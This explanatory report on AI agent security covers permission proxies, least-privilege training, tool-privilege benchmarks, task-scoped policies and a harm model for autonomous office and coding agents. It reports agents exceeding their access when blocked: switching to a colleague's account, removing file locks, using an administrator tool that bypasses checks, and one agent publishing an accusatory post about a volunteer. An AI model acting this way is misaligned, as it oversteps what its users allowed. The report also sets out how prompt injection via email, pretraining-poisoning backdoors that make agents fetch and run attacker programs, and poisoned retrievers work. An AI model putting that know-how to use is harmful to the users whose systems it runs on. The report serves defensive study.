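The first two columns probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because Uppala wrote the tasks to mislead the models and required them to call a tool every time. In a further test, Uppala let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the rules in the prompt, Claude called no tool in 99 per cent of cases, so its 11.5 per cent may be largely due to the forced choice. Llama, which had obeyed the rules best in the first test, called no tool in only 13 per cent. A company would therefore have to test its own model under its own conditions before relying on a written rule.

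The zeros in the last column follow from the design and would hold for any model. A program called a proxy sits between the model and the tools. It reads the agent's role from a signed token and passes on only the tools that role may use. If the model still names a forbidden tool, perhaps because hostile text supplied the name, the proxy checks the role again and blocks the call. Hostile text that changes the model's requests cannot change the proxy's rules. The checks typically took about 1.5 milliseconds, and the proxy never blocked a permitted call.

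This guarantee depends on the proxy having correct information. An attacker who steals the key that signs the tokens could claim any role, and one who corrupts the tool registry could pass off a harmful tool as a permitted one. The agent might also hand work to a second agent with broader access. Uppala excludes all three cases from the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover misuse of a permitted tool. If the office assistant may send mail, it can still send the wrong file even without its delete tool.

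A checkpoint can also restrict how an assistant uses a tool without removing the tool entirely. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes limits on a tool's arguments, such as the recipient of a message, and on how much data the tool returns to the model. The office assistant could then address drafts only to the supplier, and receive the price clause instead of the whole contract. The survey recommends judging such systems by the attacks they prevent, the legitimate requests they wrongly deny, and the burden they place on users.

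### Training a model to use less access

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, tried to make a model request less access in the first place. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 1,500 computer tasks. A program scored each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, acting on a broad scope and leaving lasting changes. The researchers had also set the scores that would be sufficient for each task. For each kind of authority, the excess was

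excess = max(used − sufficient, 0)

Suppose a task requires only a suggested bug fix, so the sufficient score for changing data is 0. If the model edits the file anyway and scores 0.6, the excess is 0.6, and training makes such an edit less likely.

The researchers then tested the model on 500 new tasks. Training raised the share of attempts that completed the task without excess authority from 64.36 to 98.48 per cent, and reduced the share that completed it with excess authority from 4.56 to 0.79 per cent. This amounted to 988 more safe completions but only 109 fewer cases of excess authority. Most of the gain in safe completions came from the model completing more tasks, since it had often failed to complete them before training.

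Tu and Tu reported the full results for only the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, that run reached 97.6 per cent and the other two about 86. The tasks were also synthetic, and the restraint did not carry over well to other tests. On ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents choose unnecessarily powerful tools, the trained model scored 45.0 per cent with the standard prompt and the untrained one 45.2. Training on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on that benchmark, lowered the rate to 38.05 per cent. Tu and Tu conclude that training can supplement permission checks but cannot replace them.

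Telling the model how powerful each tool is takes far fewer resources than training. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried this with eight models on the same benchmark. They labeled each tool with its class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. Each of the benchmark's 544 scenarios offers three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which can do the job. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call works.

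The labels reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. Labels that gave response times in the same format did not reduce it, so the reduction came from the information about privilege. But on most models the labels mainly delayed the use of powerful tools. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B without labels tried one ordinary tool and then switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools once before switching to the same powerful one. When the prompt also included instructions to prefer the least privilege and to retry, the model called the first ordinary tool again, and the call worked.

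The labels and the instruction together raised this model's share of tasks completed without a powerful tool from 18.8 to 51.1 per cent, the best result among models that often chose such tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely chose a powerful tool, but it usually stopped after the temporary errors and completed only 19.9 per cent of scenarios when given neither the labels nor the instruction.

### Permissions that follow the task

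A checkpoint's rules for one task will often be wrong for the next. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes a policy for each task. The policy lists the permitted tool calls, including their arguments, and ordinary software checks every call against it. As the agent learns more, the language model proposes changes to the policy. A solver, a program that works out logical relations exactly, then determines whether the new policy would allow anything the old one did not. If so, the change needs approval; otherwise it takes effect automatically.

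The table applies this to the office assistant, which must find a supplier's price and draft a reply.

| What happens | Proposed change to the policy | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The employee makes the request | None: the first policy allows reading the supplier's email and the contract, and saving a draft | No |
| The email gives the supplier's address | Allow drafts to that address only | No |
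| The contract refers to a price schedule in another folder | Allow reading that schedule | Yes |
| A hostile email asks for a list of all suppliers' prices | Allow reading the list and sending mail | Yes |

The solver can identify the last two changes as expansions, but it can't determine which one is legitimate. The approver decides that, and the company can set it to refuse all expansions, accept them all or ask a person. Refusing them all stops the attack but also blocks access to the price schedule. A person might judge both changes correctly, although Anthropic's testers approved 86.4 per cent of clearly dangerous commands. People may pay more attention if they receive fewer requests. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents with tools, only 6 per cent of policy changes needed approval.

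Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on another benchmark, ASB, while the agents remained useful. It guarantees that permissions cannot grow without approval, but if the first policy is too broad, an attacker can use whatever it allows. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly criticizes the protection for depending on correct and complete policies, and recommends that a separate model review changes in isolation from the agent. Policies written by a model may well contain errors. Tu and Tu cite a benchmark in which leading models, when asked to set permissions, withheld necessary access and granted unnecessary access.

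*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) proposes a stricter rule about which source may set each part of a permission. The user's request, the workflow instructions, the tool's definition and the computing environment each supply certain fields, and none can fill in another's. A document could then provide facts for a reply but not set its recipient. This would block a hidden instruction to write to an attacker. It would also block the supplier's harmless request to copy in its accounts office, unless the employee added that address.

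### Predicting what the user would allow

Another way to reduce interruptions is to predict how the user would answer a permission request. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data they would let an imaginary assistant share with its tools. The researchers then built a permission assistant that predicts a person's decisions from their earlier decisions and those of similar people.

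The permission assistant predicted 85.1 per cent of decisions correctly. Participants had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the test data, so a program that allowed every request would have been right 69.3 per cent of the time. With no history of a person's decisions, the permission assistant was slightly less accurate than that, at 66.9 per cent. Adding the person's decisions from one to four earlier queries raised its accuracy to 77.7 per cent.

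Wrongly granting a request matters more than wrongly refusing one, and the assistant granted 15.2 per cent of the requests that participants had refused. A company could let the assistant decide only when it is confident. In the test, this raised its accuracy to 94.4 per cent but left about three-quarters of the requests to the user. The test covered only "always share" and "never share" answers, and omitted cases in which people wanted the assistant to ask again.

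A permission assistant that perfectly predicts what someone would allow can still grant more access than the task needs. When the agent presented unnecessary data as necessary, participants shared it 78.2 per cent of the time. They were more careful with some sensitive data, and withheld social security numbers in 46.3 per cent of cases where the task required them. An assistant that copied these choices would reduce interruptions but still grant some excess access and block some legitimate work.

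### A price for extra access

Parkinson and colleagues propose making an agent's access elastic, so that it grows and shrinks automatically. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can temporarily add others, up to a limit set by its owner. Each added permission expires, and holding it uses up a budget that refills over time. The agent sees how much of the budget each option would use, so it can choose one that uses less or return a permission early.

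The price depends partly on what the permission allows. In their example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. It also rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, such as the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. The multiplier is

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already includes. Suppose the office assistant has read an email from outside the company, which is untrusted input. It now has one of the three properties, so φ is 1/3 and s is 1.5. If it also opens the confidential contract, φ rises to 2/3 and s to 3. Sending mail would add the third property and make φ equal to 1. The formula would then require division by zero, and the system refuses the request before it calculates any price.

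Because these properties last for the whole session, the office assistant could not send the supplier a reply by itself. The employee would have to send it or approve an exception.

Parkinson and colleagues simulated a coding agent with a budget of 600 units that refills by 5 units a minute. Reading a public repository's code uses 1.5 units a minute. Writing to that repository adds a second property, so holding both permissions uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that borrowed both for 20 minutes would use 240 units. One that read first, borrowed write access only when ready to make the change, and then returned both would use 93.

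In a simulated attack, a hostile issue told the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent requested temporary access to private repositories one at a time, and each request used more of its budget than the last. It gained access to eight, for 11 to 18 minutes each, before the budget ran out. The ban on the third property prevented publication regardless of the remaining budget, which only limited how much private code the agent could read.

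The proposal is untested. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and the simulated agent spent its budget carefully because they programmed it to. The experiment with labelled tools gives some reason for doubt, since most models shown a cost only postponed the expensive choice. But that experiment had no budget, so it doesn't show whether an enforced budget would work better. An attacker might also deliberately use up the budget to stop legitimate work.

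Microsoft announced a feature called Dynamic Permissions in October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026). The feature grants an agent only the permissions that an approved task needs, never more than the user has, and withdraws them as the task changes or ends. The Frontier Model Forum still lists permissions of this kind as an open research question. It notes that temporary access is poorly suited to recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

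### Restriction or detection?

Some security specialists would restrict access first, while others doubt that restriction can keep up. Noyan argues for restricting access first because an agent cannot misuse a credential it doesn't have, however clever the attack, whereas an attacker can get past a monitor by finding one wording it misses. The Frontier Model Forum also says that security should not rely on detection alone, because research on prompt injection is still immature.

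Michael Bargury of Zenity disagrees. In People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, Bargury compares keeping sensitive data away from agents to "Whac-a-Mole", because agents use people's computers and find data that nobody explicitly gave them. Bargury recommends assuming that agents will find such data and focusing on detecting misuse and responding quickly. Zenity sells such monitoring, but Bargury also calls for several layers of defence, so the disagreement is mostly about priorities.

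Restricting access at the outset assumes that someone can work out what each task needs and that every route to the data passes through the control. The first assumption is uncertain, since Noyan found that 21 per cent of tasks had missing permissions even in an invented company with 15 permissions. The second assumption fails when a tool keeps its own credential, because the system that issues permissions can't account for access it didn't grant. Restriction also can't stop the misuse of a permission the task needs, such as reading the contract.

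Detection depends on misuse looking different from normal work and on a response arriving before the damage is done. An attack like SearchLeak looks like ordinary Microsoft traffic, so a customer's monitoring software has little to detect. A leak can also take seconds. If the assistant forwards the price list in two seconds and a monitor raises an alarm after one minute, the alarm can help the company respond but can't recover the list.

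Whether to restrict access or monitor it depends on whether a mistake can be undone. Parkinson and colleagues recommend banning access if its misuse can't be undone, or requiring approval for each use. For the office assistant, this would cover payments and mail to new addresses, which are few enough to control individually. Monitoring is more useful for searches of shared folders, where nobody can check every file in advance. If one employee's assistant opens a salary file that the company shared by mistake, an alert could let the company restrict the file before thousands of others see it.

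## What changes when the assistant no longer waits for a person?

When an assistant no longer waits for a person, poisoned text can lead directly to actions, and the assistant can use its excess permissions without anyone approving it. How much the risk grows depends on which of the person's jobs the assistant takes over.

In the most closely supervised version of the office assistant, the employee starts each task, chooses the tool (for example, by opening the contract and clicking "summarise") and approves each action. In the table, the employee gives up these jobs one at a time.

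| What the employee no longer does | Effect on poisoning | Effect on excess access |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the tools | A false document or hidden command can affect which tool the assistant uses | The assistant may use a powerful tool where a weaker one would do |
| Approve the actions | A hidden command can take effect before anyone sees it | Nobody can refuse the use of a permission the task doesn't need |
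| Start the tasks | The assistant reads hostile text even when nobody has asked it anything | Attackers can exploit every permission at any hour |

### Choosing the tools

If the employee asks whether Thursday afternoon is free, a tool that reads the calendar can answer. A tool that searches the whole workspace can also answer, but it may put private mail into the model's context, where a hidden instruction could cause the model to use it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example to introduce ToolPrivBench, the benchmark that Parkinson and colleagues later used to test labelled tools.

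The benchmark has 544 scenarios and measures how often an agent uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones, whose first calls always fail. Six of the eleven models that Yang and colleagues tested did so in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. The table shows results for seven of the eleven models from the rerun by Parkinson and colleagues in October 2026.

| Model | Used a powerful tool too early, original test | Same measure, rerun | Used a powerful tool at any point, rerun |
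|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

The benchmark's own measure makes some models look more restrained than they are. It doesn't count the use of a powerful tool after all three ordinary ones have failed once, even though a second call to any of them would have worked. Kimi K2.5 usually tried the ordinary tools first, but ended up using a powerful one in 87.3 per cent of scenarios. Counting every use of a powerful tool is harsh, though, because an agent can't be sure that a retry will work. The large difference between the two results for Llama also shows how much the rates depend on the test set-up.

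Harmless failures seem to cause most of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Parkinson and colleagues tested the cause by running three small models without any failures. Without them, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in only 8.1 per cent of scenarios, and Qwen3-30B's rate fell from 63.4 to 6.1 per cent. Removing the failures made no difference to the third model, Llama.

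In one scenario, the user asked the agent to enrol a student on a biology course. The enrolment tool was briefly unavailable, so the agent used an administrator's tool that bypassed the university's checks. A clerk with both tools might have waited a minute and tried again. An attacker who can make an ordinary service fail might get an agent to use its strongest permissions without planting any text, though neither team tested this.

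Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably make it choose weaker tools. Yang and colleagues applied one such method, AgentAlign, to Qwen2.5-7B. The model's score for harmful behaviour on another benchmark fell from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but its early use of powerful tools rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. Training aimed at tool choice worked better.

All of these tests used simulated tools, in scenarios written so that a weaker tool was always enough. The rerun also didn't test a newer generation of models, so the low rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 don't show how their successors behave.

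*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) suggests that newer agents can also exceed their access when something blocks them. Some switched to a colleague's account to submit code, and others removed the protection from a locked file. One DeepSeek model's reasoning included "switching accounts might be risky. Let me just try switching accounts." These examples come from runs that automated judges had flagged, so they don't show how common the behaviour is. The judges' scores depended more on the scenario than on the model, and a different model scored highest in each scenario.

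Users complain about this too. Of the user reports classified in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 7.5 per cent described an agent going beyond the scope of its task, and 4.2 per cent described one taking a consequential action without asking. Only 1.2 per cent were complaints that an agent had asked when it didn't need to. These are shares of reports and don't measure how often tasks go wrong.

### Acting without approval

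A poisoned chatbot produces bad text, which does harm if somebody acts on it. With a command-line agent, software runs what the model writes, so the same kind of poisoning can let an attacker run a program on the user's computer. Hu and colleagues studied this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Their attack failed with 250 poisoned documents but worked with about 500,000.

The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of which were poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent through fine-tuning, preference training and practice on command-line tasks, all using only clean data. The planted behaviour was to write a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so one backdoor can serve many purposes.

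They tested two triggers. One was a rare string that the attacker would have to put in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any folder path containing a certain company's name. A user can supply the second trigger in an innocent request, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything after the training data has been collected.

| Model size | Trigger | Success in a single attempt | At least one success in 32 attempts |
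|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Ordinary | 0.7% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Ordinary | 10.9% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | Ordinary | 50.9% | 92.7% |
| 4 billion | Rare | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The last column shows the share of requests for which the agent wrote the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. The researchers prefer this measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-attempt rate is the relevant figure for the risk in a single task. Each figure is an average of three training runs, which sometimes differed greatly. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the 32-attempt rate ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent.

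The poisoned agents wrote the command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts when the trigger was absent, and models trained without poison never wrote it. The poisoned agents also did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

Clean training made this backdoor more effective. After pretraining alone, the largest model wrote the command at least once for 30.2 per cent of requests with the ordinary trigger. After clean fine-tuning, it did so for 92.0 per cent, and the later stages hardly changed that figure. Hu and colleagues explain that the model first had to learn the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Clean preference training almost eliminated the backdoors for harmful answers, but this one may have persisted because nothing in the clean data taught the agent to avoid the command.

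The format of the poisoned documents also mattered. For the largest model and the ordinary trigger, documents that imitated conversations with an agent gave a 32-attempt rate of only 3.2 per cent. The 92.7 per cent came from prose, such as technical notes, that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. A filter that looks for fake conversations would therefore miss the more dangerous documents.

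The study does not show how serious the threat is for a commercial agent. The attack succeeded more often on larger models, and the researchers expect much larger ones to be at least as vulnerable, but they tested nothing above 4 billion parameters. They planted one fixed command, which is easier to learn than an attack that adapts to its surroundings. They also counted the commands the agent wrote but did not run them, although a second model judged that 98.5 per cent of a sample from the ordinary-trigger tests would have worked. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the attack on the largest model succeeded at least once in 32 attempts for only 1.4 per cent of requests, and in 0.07 per cent of individual attempts.

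Requiring approval would give a person a chance to stop such a command, though perhaps not a good one. If users approved it as often as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands (86.4 per cent of the time), the largest agent's single-attempt rate with the ordinary trigger would fall from 50.9 per cent to about 44 per cent. Removing approval this careless would therefore add only about 7 percentage points of risk per attempt. It would add more where users read requests carefully, or where one refusal would alert the whole company.

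When no person approves the agent's commands, its permissions become much more important. The attacker's program can do only what the agent's account and computer allow. If the agent works on a machine that can't connect to outside servers, the command can't download the program. If the agent runs under an employee's account, the program may be able to open everything the employee can.

An agent that acts without approval can also do harm when nobody has attacked it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a coding agent that submitted a change to a software project. A volunteer rejected the change because an AI had written it. The agent then looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination. Its task was to contribute code, which doesn't require permission to publish posts about people. Narrower permissions or a required approval could have prevented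 the post.

### Starting tasks

An agent that starts its own tasks usually reads more outside text. An employee might ask the office assistant about a supplier's email five times a day. An agent that sorts the inbox reads every message, including those the employee would have deleted unread. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that retrieve documents repeatedly, points out that each search also gives the agent another chance to encounter an injected instruction.

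A small risk per encounter can add up. If each encounter with hostile text succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and all of n encounters fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Encounters with hostile text | If p is 1% | If p is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 2.0% |
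| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |

An agent that is a tenth as likely to be fooled by hostile text but encounters it ten times as often is no safer overall. A company can learn little about its risk from a vendor's attack success rate unless it also knows how many attacks its agent will encounter.

The formula assumes that p stays the same and that encounters are independent, so one failure does not help predict the result of the next attempt. The results of Hu and colleagues show how wrong these assumptions can be. The table applies the formula to their single-attempt rates, with n = 32.

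| Model and trigger | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, ordinary | 20% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion, ordinary | 98% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion, ordinary | Almost 100% | 92.7% |
| 4 billion, rare | 44% | 10.5% |

The formula overestimates the risk every time, probably because the backdoor worked often for some requests and hardly ever for others, so repeating a request on which it had failed added little risk. Differences between the three training runs would also make the formula overestimate the risk.

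The same could happen with hostile emails. If one email in 100 always fools the office agent and the other 99 never do, an attacker who picks one at random and sends it 100 times has a 1 per cent chance of success. Picking at random again for each of the 100 messages raises the chance to 63 per cent. A variety of attacks is therefore more dangerous than the same attack repeated.

The formula can also underestimate the risk. An attacker who sees an email fail can write a better one, which raises p for the next attempt. A false memory saved on Monday may make the agent more likely to believe a forged invoice on Friday.

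When the agent starts the task, there is also no request to check its actions against. If the employee asks for the price of a contract and the assistant proposes a payment, the mismatch is obvious. An agent told to "keep the supplier accounts in order" could have a legitimate reason to read invoices, change records or send payments. Its administrator would struggle to say which permissions are excessive, and would probably grant all of them. The agent keeps those permissions overnight, when the employee isn't there to notice a problem.

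### Can more searching correct the error?

More autonomy doesn't always make poisoning worse, because an agent that controls its own searches can search more than once. If the office assistant searches only once and finds the forged price list but not the contract, its answer will probably be wrong. An agent might search again and find the contract.

Repeated searching can improve an assistant's answers, but it can also mislead the assistant even when there is no attacker. *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026) compared an agent that searched repeatedly with a system that searched once. On 18 of 120 questions, the agent found the key document only in a later round of searching, and it scored better on average than the simpler system on these questions. In some cases, however, further searching led the agent to plausible but wrong evidence.

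Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with poisoned pages in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*. They invented consumer brands and planted pages praising them among 72,039 real web pages. Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B answered shopping questions either after one search or after several rounds of searching and reading. Both models recommended the invented brands less often when they could keep searching, with or without a warning about suspicious evidence. The benefit remained on questions where both the single-search and multi-round versions had encountered poisoned pages, so it didn't come only from avoiding those pages.

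However, the agents were not clearly better at recognising why the evidence was unreliable, and they were still easy to fool. Across ten models without the warning, agents recommended an invented brand between 31.7 and 69.4 per cent of the time when they saw the most convincing pages, which appeared to support one another with ratings, certificates and user reviews. The warning raised the share of cases in which agents found new independent evidence from about 2 to 17 per cent. Agents found such evidence equally often with crude and convincing pages, but they still recommended the invented brands more often after seeing the convincing ones (38.6 per cent, compared with 28.6).

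Repeated searching helps much less if the attacker controls the search. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) poisoned a search agent's retriever, the embedding model that ranks passages, but left the documents and the agent clean. When a question contained a trigger, such as the word "author", the retriever returned an irrelevant article about Pavia Cathedral. The agent could reword its searches, but the software sent the original question with each new search, so the trigger remained. The article appeared in every round for at least 99.8 per cent of questions with a trigger.

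The researchers note that an agent can ignore an irrelevant document, find the right evidence in a later round or answer from its own knowledge, but in their tests this did not make up for the attack. On one set of questions, the trigger reduced exactly correct answers from 44.6 to 19.2 per cent, even though the average number of searches rose from 2.2 to 3.0. In another version, designed to prolong the search, the agent searched 78 to 88 per cent more and its share of correct answers fell by 22 to 26 percentage points. An administrator might mistake the extra searching for thorough work.

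These results don't contradict the shopping experiment. The poisoned pages in that experiment left the search itself intact, so another query could return unpoisoned pages. With a poisoned retriever, every new query goes through the same compromised component.

An agent may not correct its own mistakes even when its search results have not been tampered with. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) put a model's own earlier wrong answer into the conversation and tested whether it would recover. Agents often failed to open the page with the right answer even when it was the first search result. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the rate at which agents found the right document by 8.6 percentage points, but their accuracy hardly changed. In 19 of the 51 cases where one model, Nemotron, received the decisive passage at the start,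 it kept searching until it reached its limit and gave no answer.

In a separate test that involved no searching, Pagadala and colleagues gave the models passages that contained the answer. Nemotron's accuracy was 16.1 percentage points lower when the conversation also included its confident wrong answer. A false memory might have a similar effect, since the model also receives it as something already established, but the researchers did not test this.

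A correction also has to arrive before the agent acts. Suppose the office agent reads a forged invoice, pays the account listed on it, and then finds the supplier's real account number in its third search. If the agent were only answering a question, it could still give the right number, but here the money has gone and the search only reveals the mistake. Likewise, a later search cannot recall a file that a hidden command made the agent forward. Repeated searching would help more if the agent had to gather its evidence before using a payment or sending tool than if it could act after any step.

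## How can an assistant's known risks serve as a baseline for more autonomous systems?

A company can measure the risk of its human-assisted assistant, give the assistant one more freedom, such as sending mail without approval, and measure again. The first result is the baseline, and the difference is the risk the new freedom adds. This works well for attacks that both versions face, but the baseline contains no information about risks that only the more autonomous version has.

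### One change at a time

Both versions of the office assistant must have the same model, tools, credentials and documents, do the same tasks, and receive the same hostile emails. If the company switches to a newer model on the day it removes approval, it can't tell which change caused a difference in the results.

Some of the test runs should contain no attack, because an assistant can also misuse its access by mistake. The company should count completed tasks as well, since an assistant could avoid all harm by refusing every task. Qi and colleagues recommend judging agents by process signals, such as broken constraints, as well as by final results. The company should therefore record every harmful action that the office assistant's model proposed and the employee refused, because a careful employee would otherwise make an easily fooled model look safe.

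The method is a form of marginal-risk analysis. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applies this to models whose weights anyone can download, to assess how much risk they add compared with existing technology, closed models or another reference point. An analysis has six steps: identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, show evidence of added risk, consider how easily new defences could deal with it, and state the uncertainties. The paper checked seven earlier analyses of misuse against these steps, and four offered no evidence of added risk.

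For the office assistant, the threat might be an attacker using a hostile email to steal a price list. The existing risk and defences come from the human-assisted version, the evidence comes from the second measurement, and a new defence might be an automatic check on outgoing mail. Such comparisons are still uncommon. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations of open-weight models don't systematically measure added risk.

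The company also needs to look at both the added risk and the total risk, because the total can be too high even when the increase is small. If the human-assisted assistant already leaks a file every month, a more autonomous version that leaks only slightly more often is still unacceptable.

### A simple model of harm

Four factors determine the expected harm in a month:

H = n × p × u × h

Here n is the number of times the assistant encounters hostile text, p is the chance that the model follows it, u is the chance that nothing stops the resulting action, and h is the harm that the assistant's access then allows.

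The table applies this to an email with a hidden instruction to send out the list of suppliers' prices. All the numbers are invented.

| Version | n | p | u | h | Expected monthly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee starts each task and approves outgoing mail | 5 | 2% | 80% | £50,000 | £4,000 |
| Employee starts each task, no approval | 5 | 2% | 100% | £50,000 | £5,000 |
| Agent reads the whole inbox, no approval | 50 | 2% | 100% | £50,000 | £50,000 |
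| Same agent, with an account that opens only one supplier's folder | 50 | 2% | 100% | £2,000 | £2,000 |

Removing approval raises the harm by a quarter. Letting the agent read the whole inbox multiplies it by ten, and switching to the narrow account then divides it by 25. In this example, the account's access has the largest effect and approval the smallest.

A more careful employee would change that order. Removing approval multiplies the harm by 1/u, because the other three factors stay the same. If the employee let through 10 per cent of harmful actions, the first version would cause £500 of harm a month, and removing approval would multiply that by ten. At the 86.4 per cent approval rate of Anthropic's testers, the multiplier would be only 1.16. Replacing the employee with an automatic check could reduce the harm, since the one Anthropic tested let through 11 per cent of the same commands.

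Measuring the factors separately also takes far fewer tests. In the first two rows, 1.6 and 2 per cent of hostile emails succeed. The company would need about 17,000 test attacks on each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. But if it showed employees 200 planted requests and they approved 80 per cent, it could estimate their approval rate to within about 6 percentage points.

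The formula treats the factors as independent, but they aren't always. An attacker who knows that an employee must approve each email can make the request look routine, which raises u. The formula also counts every success in full, although a second theft of the same list does little further harm. If only the first success counts, the first version costs about £3,900 a month and the third about £31,800, which makes the third about 8 times as harmful rather than 12.5 times.

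### Levels of autonomy

A company needs defined levels of autonomy to change an assistant's autonomy by one degree. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and names five levels after the user's role. The right-hand column applies these levels to the office assistant.

| Level | User's role | In the office |
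|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The employee plans the work and asks for help with parts of it, such as summarising the contract |
| 2 | Collaborator | The employee and the assistant divide the work, and the employee can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The assistant plans and does the work, and asks the employee for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The assistant asks only when it is stuck or before an important step, such as sending mail |
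| 5 | Observer | The employee can read the log and switch the assistant off, but nothing else |

This scheme suits the comparison because the paper's example keeps the model, tools and computer the same at every level. The paper also separates autonomy from agency, which it defines as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. Agency depends partly on tools, so a program that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for advice has high agency and low autonomy.

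The levels don't cover who starts a task, though changing that made a large difference in the invented figures. The paper's example begins with a user's request even at level 5, so the scheme doesn't distinguish an agent that waits for a request from one that reads every incoming email. A company would have to separately record who starts each task.

The paper also proposes an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. The agent tries a set of tasks alone, and a user then gives it more and more help until it reaches a chosen success rate. This measures how much help the agent needs to finish its work. Security may require more user involvement, because an agent can complete every task alone and still leak a file.

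### Which risks carry over?

Some of what a company learns about risk from a human-assisted assistant applies directly to a more autonomous version, and some of it understates the danger. The autonomous version also has some risks that the company has no earlier measurements for.

| Risk | What more autonomy changes | What the baseline tells the company |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the model | The trigger may come up more often | How often the trigger works carries over if the model is the same |
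| False document | The agent may act on the false statement itself | The rate of false answers carries over, but the harm can grow |
| Hidden command | It can take effect before anyone sees it | The chance that the model obeys carries over, but the harm grows |
| Excess permission | Nobody can refuse its use | The list of permissions carries over, but the risk grows |
| Misleading approval request | There is nobody left to mislead | The risk disappears |
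| Spread between agents | One compromised agent can pass hostile text to others | There is no counterpart |

The first row holds only if the model stays the same. If the company moves to a model with further training as an agent, it must test again, because in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, agent training on clean data made the planted command more likely to appear.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, sort risks in a similar way. They call a risk inherent if it comes from the underlying model and exists at every level of autonomy, and amplified if autonomy makes it worse. Inaccuracy is both, while privacy and security risks are amplified. A third group, countervailing, covers values such as efficiency, where autonomy brings both benefits and risks. They based these categories on a review of research and product descriptions,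 so they predict which risks should grow but don't measure by how much.

A single-agent test can still help with the last row of the table, because it measures how easily one agent is fooled. Suppose each compromised agent sends hostile text to 20 others, and each of those follows it with probability p. The average number of agents that one agent compromises is

R = 20 × p

If R is below 1, the attack dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − R) agents, including the first. With a p of 2 per cent, R is 0.4 and the average is 1.7 agents. With 4 per cent, R is 0.8 and the average is 5. With 6 per cent, R is 1.2, and the attack can keep growing until it runs out of agents. These numbers are also invented, but they show that a modest change in one agent can have a very large effect on a network. The calculation also requires the number of contacts, which testing one assistant doesn't reveal,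 and an agent may trust a message from a colleague's agent more than an email from a stranger.

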